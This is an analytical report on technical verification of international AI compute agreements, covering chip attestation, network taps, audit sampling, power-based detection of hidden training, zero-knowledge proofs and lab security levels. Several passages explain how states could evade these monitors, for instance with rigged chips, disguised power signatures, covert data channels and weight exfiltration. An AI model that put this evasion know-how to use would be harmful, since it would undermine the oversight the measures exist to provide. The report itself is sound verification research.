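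Stolen keys are routinely cancelled, but only after someone notices the theft, and a government that uses a key secretly with the manufacturer's help may leave no sign of it. Gloria Z suggests spreading the trust across several parties' keys, or using a physically unclonable function. This is a circuit that derives a key from tiny, accidental differences between chips, so the manufacturer doesn't have to create and install one. The verifier still needs to know which keys belong to real chips. Petrie and Aarne propose that every party monitoring the factory publish its own list of the devices' public keys, so that outsiders can compare them. If Chinese observers had recorded the key of each chip leaving the production line, their list would not include a key that an American company later certified for a non-existent chip. This could work for future chips, but no foreign observers were present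 when existing ones were made.

Software updates pose a similar problem, because normally only the manufacturer can sign them, and it could sign one that falsifies reports. Petrie and Aarne would have the device accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties had signed it. Suppose the parties are the United States, China and a neutral body. If two signatures are enough, the neutral body and one government can impose an update on the other. If all three are required, nobody can be outvoted, but either government can block the repair of a flaw it is secretly exploiting. Rivals would probably insist on unanimity and accept slower repairs.

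### Publishing the design and cutting chips open

Several projects publish designs for the small component that holds a chip's keys and checks its software. Gloria Z names OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and says that commercial products such as Chromebooks already contain some of this work. Aarne and Petrie think governments could use such designs directly, after a joint review in which the designers justify every choice. A state that was still suspicious could insist on a new design developed jointly from the start.

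A sound design for one component does not make the whole chip trustworthy. Baker and colleagues warn that the published component could be a decoy that is on the chip but doesn't control it. The inspector therefore has to examine how the component connects to the rest of the chip, and the manufacturer may regard those connections as trade secrets. Baker and colleagues add that revealing them might do less harm than it seems, since thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip designs.

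The rival state also has to confirm that the factory built what the designers published. Laboratories can do this by stripping a chip layer by layer, photographing each layer under an electron microscope and reconstructing the circuit from the images. Companies already use these methods to investigate faulty chips and settle patent disputes. But a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few millionths of a millimetre across. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping many copies of the chip, each to a different layer. They still list the final step, checking that the scanned layout matches the published design, as an open research problem.

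The examination destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If they choose a share *p* of the devices at random and *n* devices are rigged, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one device in 1,000, which would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one device from a rigged batch of 1,000. Whether that is enough again depends on the cap. The table applies their sampling rate to a data centre with 100,000 chips and, using the earlier assumptions about speed, shows how many chips a cheat would have to rig to break each cap within a year.

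| Cap on training | Rigged chips needed | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 8% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 55% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | Practically certain |

Inspectors could enforce the lowest cap by taking a larger sample. They would have to destroy about 3,700 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of including one of the 80 rigged ones. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, the destroyed chips would cost about $110 million, compared with $3 billion for all the chips in the data centre. That is expensive but not absurd for an agreement between great powers, though the estimate excludes the cost of microscopes and assumes that examiners recognise a rigged chip when they see one.

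Even a perfect sample would miss some kinds of cheating. A government that misused the manufacturer's master key wouldn't need to rig any chips. A weakness in the published design would be in every chip, so comparing chips with the design wouldn't reveal it. Stealing a powerful model might require only one compromised device, as Aarne and Petrie point out, and any affordable sample would be unlikely to include it.

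### Protecting the chip after delivery

Even if a chip leaves the factory intact, it then spends years in the hands of the party under inspection. A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one destroys the chip or its keys. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for verifying past work if inspectors can visit. They suggest seals and round-the-clock cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material. Some older seals can apparently be defeated, but a cheat would find it hard to defeat thousands of them unnoticed.

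The most secure enclosures on the market protect small chips that handle encryption keys, for instance in banking. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the top rating under the relevant American standard, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures. They could not estimate the cost per device, which matters because a cheat who needs 80 chips can spend about a thousand times as much on each as one with the same budget who needs 79,000. An AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or liquid through while keeping tools out. Enclosing a whole rack is easier, but a rack holds more chips, so someone will need to open it more often for repairs.

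### A device with parts from both sides

If rival states cannot agree on a device to trust, each could supply part of one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a small processor to each AI chip to act as a trusted third party between states. Aarne and Petrie describe a version with two such processors, one from each bloc, built to the same specification. Both perform every check, and the device accepts a result only if both processors get the same one. A backdoor in the American processor would be useless unless the Chinese one had a matching backdoor. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude.

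This arrangement protects the inspector better than the owner. If the device locks whenever the two processors disagree, either bloc could stop the other's data centres by making its own processor give wrong answers. A third processor would allow a majority vote, but the rivals would have to agree on who makes it. The circuit that compares the answers also needs an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They think the duplication might raise the cost of the security from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent, which is small compared with the value of an agreement. Nobody has shown that such a device would work at the scale of a frontier cluster.

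### Replacing old chips or adapting them

States could build the security into new chips or add it to existing ones. Published estimates of how long each would take are rough and assume that development goes reasonably well.

| Approach | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New software on existing chips | The fastest, with no firm figure | Depends on whatever security the chips already have |
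| Tamper-evident enclosures for existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Inspectors have to visit |
| A monitoring processor added to existing chips | Under 2 years to design and test one version, plus time to install it | Easier to separate from the chip it monitors |
| Security built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Leaves the old chips in use |

The third estimate comes from Scher and Thiergart and the others from Petrie and Aarne. The estimate for new chips includes one to four years to change all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to make the old one obsolete for frontier work. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the process would finish between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

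Replacing chips ahead of labs' usual schedule would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Adding a device to each chip instead, at 5 per cent of the chip's price, would cost $6 billion. Petrie and Aarne consider a cost increase of about 5 per cent tolerable where regulation requires it, and estimate that the research needed for a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. Waiting for labs to replace their chips as usual would avoid most of the expense but leave the agreement with weak evidence for years.

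Waiting would also work less well under a strict cap. Old chips that are no longer competitive for frontier training can still contribute to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so states would have to register, adapt or destroy them. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census based on manufacturers' records, then recalling as many chips as possible.

It is probably best to adapt existing chips while building better security into their successors. Research on both could begin before any treaty, since labs also want to protect their weights from thieves. Until that work is done, a chip's report is better suited to domestic regulation than to an agreement between rivals, because a company would struggle to hide a large effort to defeat the chip's security. Rivals could still use the report as one piece of evidence among several, or choose a design that does not require them to trust the AI chip, like the one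 in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*.

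## Can monitoring equipment outside the chip do the job?

A verifier who doubts a lab's chips can record what goes into them and what comes out. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) describes equipment for this that rival states could add to existing data centres. Each side would need to trust only its own computers. Cankaya works at MIRI, whose draft treaty sets the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, and offers the paper as a working draft for other experts to correct.

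### From weight snapshots to network taps

Checking AI work by repeating part of it is an older idea. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training. The lab would later produce a record of the run, and a verifier would repeat the declared training from one snapshot to see whether it led to the next. Work on proof of training data extended this method to check whether a lab had used the data it declared. A lab might forge a record that passes such a test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting these forgeries as an open problem.

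Shavit's snapshots come from the chip, so the verifier still has to trust the chip. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) move the job to the small added processor that Petrie, Aarne and others proposed as a trusted third party. Baker and colleagues class FlexHEGs as network taps, because the processor intercepts the data that chips exchange and compares it with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart mention a stricter use, in which chips run only with an authorisation for the whole cluster. That would make the monitor a means of enforcement, and Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

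Both sides have to trust a FlexHEG, which may be unrealistic. Cankaya points out that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the 2026 design, both sides need to be able to inspect and trust only non-digital parts, such as glass fibres, one-way optical links and enclosures.

### Recording the traffic

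The equipment surrounds a group of servers containing perhaps a few hundred AI chips, so data can enter and leave only through a monitored cable. A splitter, at its simplest two glass fibres fused together, copies the light in the cable to a tap. The tap divides the traffic into blocks and hashes each one, using fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram and that never interpret the contents. The hashes go to the verifier. The lab keeps the traffic and records in a manifest what each stretch was, such as an answer to a customer or a file transfer.

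By default, the taps do not record what chips inside the group send one another. Those links carry far more data, which makes them expensive to tap, and most of it is intermediate numbers that mean little on their own.

A tap built by the lab's rival might send out more than hashes, so a second splitter gives the lab a copy of everything the tap sends, and the lab computes the hashes itself to compare. A rigged tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light pulses. To remove it, the lab's own equipment converts the signal to electricity and sends it on as new light, at times the lab chooses. The verifier might then suspect the lab of altering the hashes on the way, so another splitter returns a copy to her tap. Two months earlier, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) had described a related tap,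 in which processors from mutually distrustful parties check each other's hashes.

### From a challenge to a verdict

Once the verifier holds the hashes, the lab can no longer change its story. The audit then has five steps:

1. *The verifier chooses hashes at random.* She sends her choice into the data centre over a link that carries light in only one direction.
2. *The lab supplies the matching data.* It goes to a guarded room inside the lab's own data centre, along with whatever the auditors need to repeat the work, including the weights. The room holds three small clusters, one trusted by the lab, one by the verifier and one by a third party. None has an outside connection except the monitored links.
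3. *Each cluster hashes the data.* If the result differs from the hash that the tap sent, or the data is missing, the lab has failed.
4. *Each cluster repeats the work.* It compares the result with the recorded one, then checks whether the work was allowed, for instance whether it was training and whether the model was an approved one.
5. *The clusters compare their verdicts.* If they agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

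| Stage | What the verifier could learn | What the lab could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Roughly how much traffic the site handles | Nothing new, since the traffic is its own |
| Challenge | Nothing yet | Which records she is checking, too late to alter them |
| Re-running | Nothing, provided her cluster cannot communicate with her | Possibly what the checking software looks for |
| Verdict | Pass, or the hashes of suspicious records | The same |

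The third row carries most of the risk for the lab, because a computer built by its rival handles its weights, code and customers' data. Cankaya says leaking even a few bits from this room could matter. But the room may hold as few as three racks, so the lab can guard it much more strictly than a whole data centre.

The verifier's cluster also needs fast chips, which her own country may not make. Cankaya proposes giving her a small, simple processor of her own to control a fast commercial chip. The small processor passes the inputs to the fast chip but withholds the recorded answer, so even a rigged chip has to do the calculation to produce a match.

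This arrangement partly answers Daley's worry that a rival could reanalyse records with better tools, because the verifier takes home only hashes and verdicts. Cankaya does want auditors to run new software on old records, since a cheat cannot foresee what future software will detect, but they would run it in the guarded room. A lab could insist on approving each new program first, and the small processor could run only programs that both sides had signed.

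### Getting the same answer twice

Re-running work is useful only if honest work gives the same result each time, and on AI chips it often does not. A chip rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

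*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce these rounding decisions. The auditor needs to know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the lab divided the work among chips, and how many requests each chip handled together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it can be recorded as one whole number. But labs regard some of this information as algorithmic secrets, so it can't leave the guarded room.

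Cankaya demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, using a simulator not yet optimized for speed. A looser test would allow small differences, but a cheater could hide information in them.

### How many records to check

The formula for finding rigged chips also works for records. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one of them is

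1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Cankaya gives these values:

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Practically certain | 95% |

The formula does not include the size of the data centre, so a huge site needs no more samples than a small one. To break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, a cheat with 100,000 chips would have to disguise about 0.08 per cent of their work as something else. The verifier would need about 3,700 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding some of it. Inspectors would have had to destroy the same number of chips, but re-running a record destroys nothing, and the verifier could do 3,700 checks every week.

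Deterring cheating may require fewer checks than reliably detecting it. In the invented example about inspections, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passed 20 per cent. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, about 220 checks give a 20 per cent chance of finding a false one, while a 95 per cent chance requires about 3,000.

The formula assumes that the cheater cannot predict which records the verifier will choose, and that a check always recognises a false record. If checks recognise false records only half the time, the verifier needs about 600 of them instead of 300. A more serious problem is that *f* depends only on the number of records, not on the harm involved. A state could do a great deal of damage with a few dozen answers from a forbidden model, and a random sample would almost certainly miss them among billions of harmless ones.

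The checks must also pass honest records. If faults cause one check in 1,000 to fail, there is a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks. A cheat could then dismiss a real violation as another fault. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors before relying on it and to agree in advance how an investigation would work. Mistaken judgements about Iraq's weapons show the danger of a government treating ambiguous evidence as proof.

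Above all, the formula assumes that the records cover all the work. No sample of recorded traffic can include a job that produced none.

### Accounting for the power

Chips may work for a long time before anything crosses the monitored cable. Compute accounting looks for such work by checking that the declared jobs add up to everything the chips could have done. With a power meter, the calculation is:

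unexplained energy = energy measured − least the declared work could have used − least the cooling and other equipment could have used

most hidden work = unexplained energy ÷ least energy per hidden operation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site uses 100 megawatt-hours. The declared work should have taken 85 to 95 of them, and cooling and other equipment 5 to 7. The low ends add up to 90, so up to 10 megawatt-hours might have gone into hidden work. If the verifier repeats some of the declared work on similar chips and narrows the estimate for that work to between 94 and 95, at most 1 megawatt-hour is unexplained. But if a hidden operation needs half as much energy as a declared one, the cheat can run twice as many hidden operations as declared ones on the same energy.

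*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyses this margin of error. When a verifier reads the meter and checks only the precision of the numbers in the declared work, the paper's worst-case measure of hidden computing is 1.16. Further checks reduce it to 0.059, a factor of about 20. Re-running the declared work narrows the margin but cannot remove it, because the verifier's hardware never exactly matches the lab's.

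Even a margin of 1 per cent is too wide for the lowest cap, because at a site with 100,000 chips it leaves room for the equivalent of 1,000 hidden chips. Baker and colleagues add that nobody can yet reliably estimate how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster. Without that estimate, a lab could declare an inefficient job and use the spare computing power for undeclared work.

A meter can also show what kind of work the chips are doing. In most large training runs, all the chips calculate, exchange results and start again together, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when its pace drifts. On simulated data with two meter readings a second, the program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator had falsely declared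 as serving customers but had not otherwise disguised, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight disguises. The only one that worked made the rhythm extremely irregular, and it hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with one false alarm per 1,000 runs. In small experiments, training with the disguise also took 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same quality. These results are encouraging for the looser kind of pause, in which labs may serve customers but not train, though nobody should rely on the method before a trial with real frontier clusters. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, try to make the same distinction with readings from the computers' own software. Collecting these readings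 adds no overhead, but a state that controls the computers could falsify them.

The verifier could also test whether a server has room for a hidden job. She fills its memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it and times the replies. A server that had kept space for something else would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, which would delay its replies. Fetching data from another machine takes one or two microseconds, compared with roughly 100 nanoseconds from local memory. Cankaya estimates that filling the fast memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, so the verifier could run this test only occasionally.

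Finally, a cheat might try to get data past the taps, perhaps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks filters and jamming could plausibly keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not stop them altogether. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a model with a trillion weights (1.6 × 10¹³ bits) would take about 500 years. But the same leak could carry about 60 tokens of text a second, so it is a much greater problem for a ban on certain uses of AI than for a limit on training.

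### Proofs that need no guarded room

With a zero-knowledge proof, the lab would not have to let its rival's computer handle its weights. The lab would compute the proof itself and send it to the verifier, who could check it in seconds. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Cankaya reports that an early system, ZKML, took about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with only 81 million weights. A later one, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly.

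The original calculation takes about 2 × 13 billion × 2,048, or 5.3 × 10¹³, FLOP. An A100 running at 40 per cent of its capacity can do that in under half a second, so the proof takes nearly 2,000 times as long as the calculation.

Proving every calculation is therefore infeasible, but a verifier needs only a sample. Cankaya imagines 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day. If 100 GPUs were dedicated to proofs, they could produce about 11,000 a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules. A single GPU could repeat those 11,000 calculations in about 80 minutes, not counting the extra work of reproducing the rounding exactly.

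For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to need only 10 times as much computation, so 1,000 GPUs, or 0.5 per cent of the total, would give the same assurance. This estimate extends a trend from smaller models well beyond the sizes tested. If the computation grew in proportion to model size, the same audit would need 10,000 GPUs, or 5 per cent.

Methods that need less computation prove less. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds about a tenth of a second to a 10-second answer from a 13-billion-weight model, but does not prove that the whole calculation was correct. *IMMACULATE* (2026) combines hashed logs with random audits to help customers check whether an AI company has secretly given them a cheaper model. The logs take about 1 kilobyte per token. The company can delete them if nobody asks for an audit, but under a treaty it would have to keep them. At 17 billion requests a day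 of 1,000 tokens each, the logs would take up 17 petabytes a day.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also reveal information that a frontier lab may want to keep secret. The usual systems hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, including the number and arrangement of its layers. Researchers have built a version that reveals only the model's approximate size, but it was built for an older type of model used mainly for images. The proofs also work with whole numbers, so they do not exactly reproduce the rounding of an AI chip.

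All these figures are for running a finished model. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that zero-knowledge proofs can also verify training, which they say no existing technical method can do. Re-running is the more practical choice for an agreement in the next few years. Proofs would be worth the extra computation to a lab that refused to have a rival's computer in its building.

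### How much the verdicts could leak

A long series of verdicts could leak information, whichever method produces them. The six-task study that Daley cites measured this leakage, but designers can also limit it in advance. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI model acts as the auditor inside a trusted execution environment. It reads the lab's private files and answers questions about them with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most 2 bits, so a limit of about 40 questions per session keeps the total to about 80 bits.

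The lab would also have to limit the number of sessions, as with published audit scores. For harder questions, the system allows the auditor to send the files to a large commercial model, which would let the company running that model see them.

Failed checks in the guarded room can also leak information. Cankaya notes that the verifier's cluster could pass on one bit by deliberately giving a wrong verdict, and proposes a limit on such faults. The limit should depend on the number of checks, because a cluster that can choose which one of 300 checks to spoil can pass on about 8 bits with a single fault.

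### Why training is harder to check

The 2026 design is better suited to answering customers' requests than to training, although a pause or a cap would mainly concern training. A customer's request may occupy only a few chips, and the answer soon leaves through the cable. In a training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so the verifier might have to draw the monitored perimeter around the whole cluster or else tap the fast internal links. Cankaya suggests recording random samples of that traffic to keep the cost down, but engineers are still finding out whether they can reliably split such fast optical signals.

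Re-running is also slower. Suppose the trillion-weight model from the earlier examples trains in a million steps, each of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Holding the model in memory during training takes a few hundred H100s. With 300, a verifier could repeat one step in about 17 minutes and 300 steps in three and a half days. That is a short time for checking a run of several months, but each party would need its own 300 chips, far more than the three racks Cankaya hopes for. The lab would also have to keep the weights from just before each step the verifier might choose, or be able to recreate them.

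### What engineers have built

Most of the components exist in some form, but nobody has assembled them into a working system and let a determined opponent attack it.

| Component | What exists | What is still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial devices, such as the 60 that record traffic at the Frankfurt stock exchange | A tap with fixed circuits that withstands attack by a rival state |
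| Filters for hidden messages in traffic | A reprogrammed network switch at Rice University | A version with fixed circuits |
| Exact re-running | A simulator tested on a 4-billion-weight model | A fast version for frontier models |
| Guarded room | Nuclear devices that analyse a warhead's radiation and report only pass or fail | A room with three rival clusters for AI |
| Detecting training from power use | Tests on simulated data | Trials at a frontier data centre |
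| Memory tests | First experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design | Telling one server's memory from another's over a network |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs for running a 13-billion-weight model | Proofs for frontier training |
| FlexHEGs | Published designs | A device that works across a frontier cluster |

Cankaya's goal is a system that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. The table suggests that the full system is further away than that. But states could install taps first and start collecting hashes while engineers were still working on the guarded room, because an auditor can check a record long after the tap has hashed it. Labs would have to keep the underlying data in the meantime, since the design treats missing data as a failed check.

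## Does stronger lab security make an agreement easier to keep?

A lab that installs a guarded room has to let its rival's computers handle its model weights. The lab can accept that more easily if it controls everything that leaves the building, which also makes theft difficult. But a state that intends to break an agreement could use equally good security to hide a forbidden project.

### RAND's levels and the labs' position

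RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a lab at that level should be able to stop from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attackers the lab should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
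| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

The last two rows apply to an agreement between great powers. Even SL5 does not guarantee that a system will stop such operations, since the definition requires only that it "could plausibly be claimed" to stop them.

In March 2026 a non-profit task force published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts with years and up to $1 billion to spend, and wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, a lab keeps its weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that itself has no outside connections. The network runs inside shielded, windowless areas modelled on the rooms where American agencies handle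 secret intelligence. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

Anthropic's policy shows how far one lab has committed itself on security. An early version, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, aimed to stop non-state attackers from stealing weights. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that the new version keeps the earlier protections, adds insiders as a threat and recommends SL4 for the industry. That recommendation is not a claim that Anthropic has reached SL4. OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, but their involvement does not commit either company to it.

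Practice may lag behind policy. *Security*, an undated talk by the draft's lead author, mentions that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. A lab that allows this does not meet even SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.

### What a theft would do to an agreement

A covert project that steals a finished model can skip the training that a verifier looks for. It gains the benefit of perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP of training and needs only enough chips to run and improve the model.

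Stolen methods also reduce the computing a covert project needs. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result roughly threefold a year, similar to the estimate Scher and Thiergart cite. At that rate, methods two years ahead of the project's own would cut its needs to a ninth. A training run that would have taken 9,000 chips would take 1,000, which the project could cool with the same equipment as a hotel.

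Each government therefore has reason to want the other's labs well guarded, at least against countries outside the agreement, though it would presumably prefer that its own spies could still get in.

Good security can also make a lab more willing to admit monitors. In the invented inspection example, a deal became possible once the owner halved what each day of inspection revealed. Escorts and limits on outgoing data could similarly reduce what an inspection reveals.

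*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) quotes a report in which the consultancy Gladstone AI called leading labs "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". A foreign inspector would add little to what spies can already learn from such a lab. But once the lab has closed the routes spies use, inspection becomes the easiest way to learn its secrets, and Coe and Vaynman's trade-off gets worse. Stronger security makes inspection more acceptable only if it also controls what the inspectors and their equipment can take out.

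### What the same walls can hide

Labs would take the same security measures whether they were keeping an agreement or breaking it. Thiergart and colleagues' draft calls for shielding against radio signals and for equipment that stops outsiders from analysing the power line. Labs have good reason to want these protections. Arnold describes an attack, reported by Gladstone AI, that reconstructed a small model's design from its hardware's power use alone.

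Kimpson and colleagues' method for detecting hidden training also depends on changes in power use. Filters that remove fast signals might leave the slower changes caused by training intact, but a lab that feared leaks through its power line would want to smooth those too. A meter that reports only the total energy used each hour would be a compromise. It would reveal much less about the model and still support compute accounting, but the verifier would no longer see the slower changes. Shielding does not remove heat, so the verifier could still use satellites to estimate the size of the site from its cooling equipment.

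Security would also weaken a ban on deliberate concealment like the one in the 1972 treaties. A state accused of hiding a cluster could answer that it was protecting the cluster from thieves, and might be telling the truth. Negotiators would need to list the protective measures that labs may use and say what evidence a state must offer in exchange for each.

### Measure by measure

The table compares the main security measures. Most come from Thiergart and colleagues' draft and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' security levels. Neither document covers a foreign verifier, so the last two columns are inferences.

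| Measure | Against theft | For a verifier | Where the two conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Keeps unknown or counterfeit chips off the network | Gives a total for compute accounting | Reveals capacity and suppliers that a rival could target |
| Physical perimeter | Keeps intruders out | Leaves few doors to watch for chips and drives | Keeps inspectors out and blocks signals they could measure |
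| Access logs | Show who came near the weights | Show whether visits and deliveries fit the declared work | The lab keeps the logs and can alter them; names help a rival recruit spies |
| Tamper evidence | Shows that someone has opened a chip | Shows that the lab has not modified it | A chip that erases itself also erases evidence |
| Limits on outgoing data | Make stealing weights very slow | Make it hard to share a training run with another site | Less evidence can leave |
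| Isolation from networks | Stops remote hacking | Leaves few cables to tap | Prevents remote reporting |
| Compartmented staff | No single person can betray everything | Little | No single person can confirm what the lab did |

Some of these conflicts are easy to reduce. A lab could send the verifier a hash of each day's access log, so that the verifier could detect any later changes to the log. The lab could also disclose its chips' identities without naming every supplier.

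Allowing a rival's monitoring device inside the perimeter is harder. The draft bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from the protected area, which rules out the round-the-clock cameras that Petrie and Aarne suggest. It also forbids outside connections and lets only software that the lab has tested and signed run near the weights. A computer built by the rival to re-run the lab's work would probably break several of these rules. The draft doesn't provide for foreign monitors, even though its lead author also worked with Scher on ways of verifying AI agreements.

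The lab could accommodate human inspectors more easily, because the draft already admits people without the highest clearance, such as suppliers, if a fully cleared employee stays with them and logs everything they do. For equipment, the lab could treat the guarded room as a separate weight enclave and carry the weights there on an encrypted drive, so that the rival's computer never connected to the main cluster. Cameras could use wired connections and store recordings on site. The lab would have to write these exceptions into its rules, and each would need its own defences.

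The verifier must also believe that the security measures work as described. Under the draft, a lab's own security chief certifies its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives any meaningful assurance. A rival state would be very unlikely to accept this certification, so inspectors would need to examine at least the measures they rely on, such as the device that limits outgoing data.

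### How long would it take to steal the weights?

Thiergart and colleagues would have hardware limit how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that a thief who defeats every other defence still runs out of time. They leave the exact limit open. Suppose it is 1 megabyte per second and the weights take up 5 terabytes:

5 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days.

That assumes the thief has the whole link to herself. If she can use only 1 per cent of it without attracting attention, she needs almost 16 years. If she can compress the weights to a quarter of their size, the 58 days fall to about 14. The same limit does almost nothing to protect a method, as these illustrative sizes show:

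| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 5 terabytes | 58 days |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 megabytes | 2 seconds |
| Short description of a method | 5 kilobytes | 0.005 seconds |
| Method an engineer has memorised | Nothing crosses the link | None |

The limit also works only where the useful output is much smaller than the model, which is plausible for a research site but not for one that serves the public. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 GPUs answer 17 billion requests a day. At 1,000 tokens per answer and 4 bytes per token, the answers total nearly 800 megabytes a second. A link that fast could carry 5 terabytes in under two hours, so a lab would have to rely on other defences at such a site.

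The bandwidth limit helps a verifier by making distributed training harder, because sites that share a training run have to exchange results. One full exchange for a trillion-weight model, at 2 bytes per weight, is 2 terabytes and would take 23 days at 1 megabyte per second. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their limit may make training across several sites infeasible, and speculate that labs might carry the results between sites on physical drives each day. A verifier who had confirmed the limit and could watch for drives being carried in or out would have good evidence that a declared site was not secretly contributing to a larger run. Compressed exchanges could weaken that evidence, and a hidden site could operate without the limit.

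The verifier's equipment needs very little of the link's bandwidth. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so a channel of 1 kilobyte per second could carry about 31 hashes a second, or 2.7 million a day. Stealing 5 terabytes through it would take 158 years. But a rigged device could send a short description of a training method through the same channel in five seconds. To protect its methods, the lab must therefore check the content of what the device sends as well as the amount. In Cankaya's design, the lab does this by computing the hashes itself.

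### Why weights and methods call for different answers

A lab can keep its weights in a few places, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts to adapt the RAND levels to methods, and they list 44 ways to steal methods. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose head co-wrote the 2024 report, lists 38 ways to steal weights. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give something away in casual conversation or at a conference. They also found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough to explain in casual conversation.

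A cheat can use stolen weights immediately, but they become outdated. A stolen method can improve every model the cheat trains afterwards, if it has the chips and engineers to use the method. The two kinds of theft overlap somewhat, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

Protecting methods against the most capable states would change how researchers live. At the highest security level described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, staff cannot work remotely or in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the lab restricts their travel and may house them on site. The experts agreed that such measures would be a heavy burden but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Some researchers would rather give up secrecy about methods altogether.

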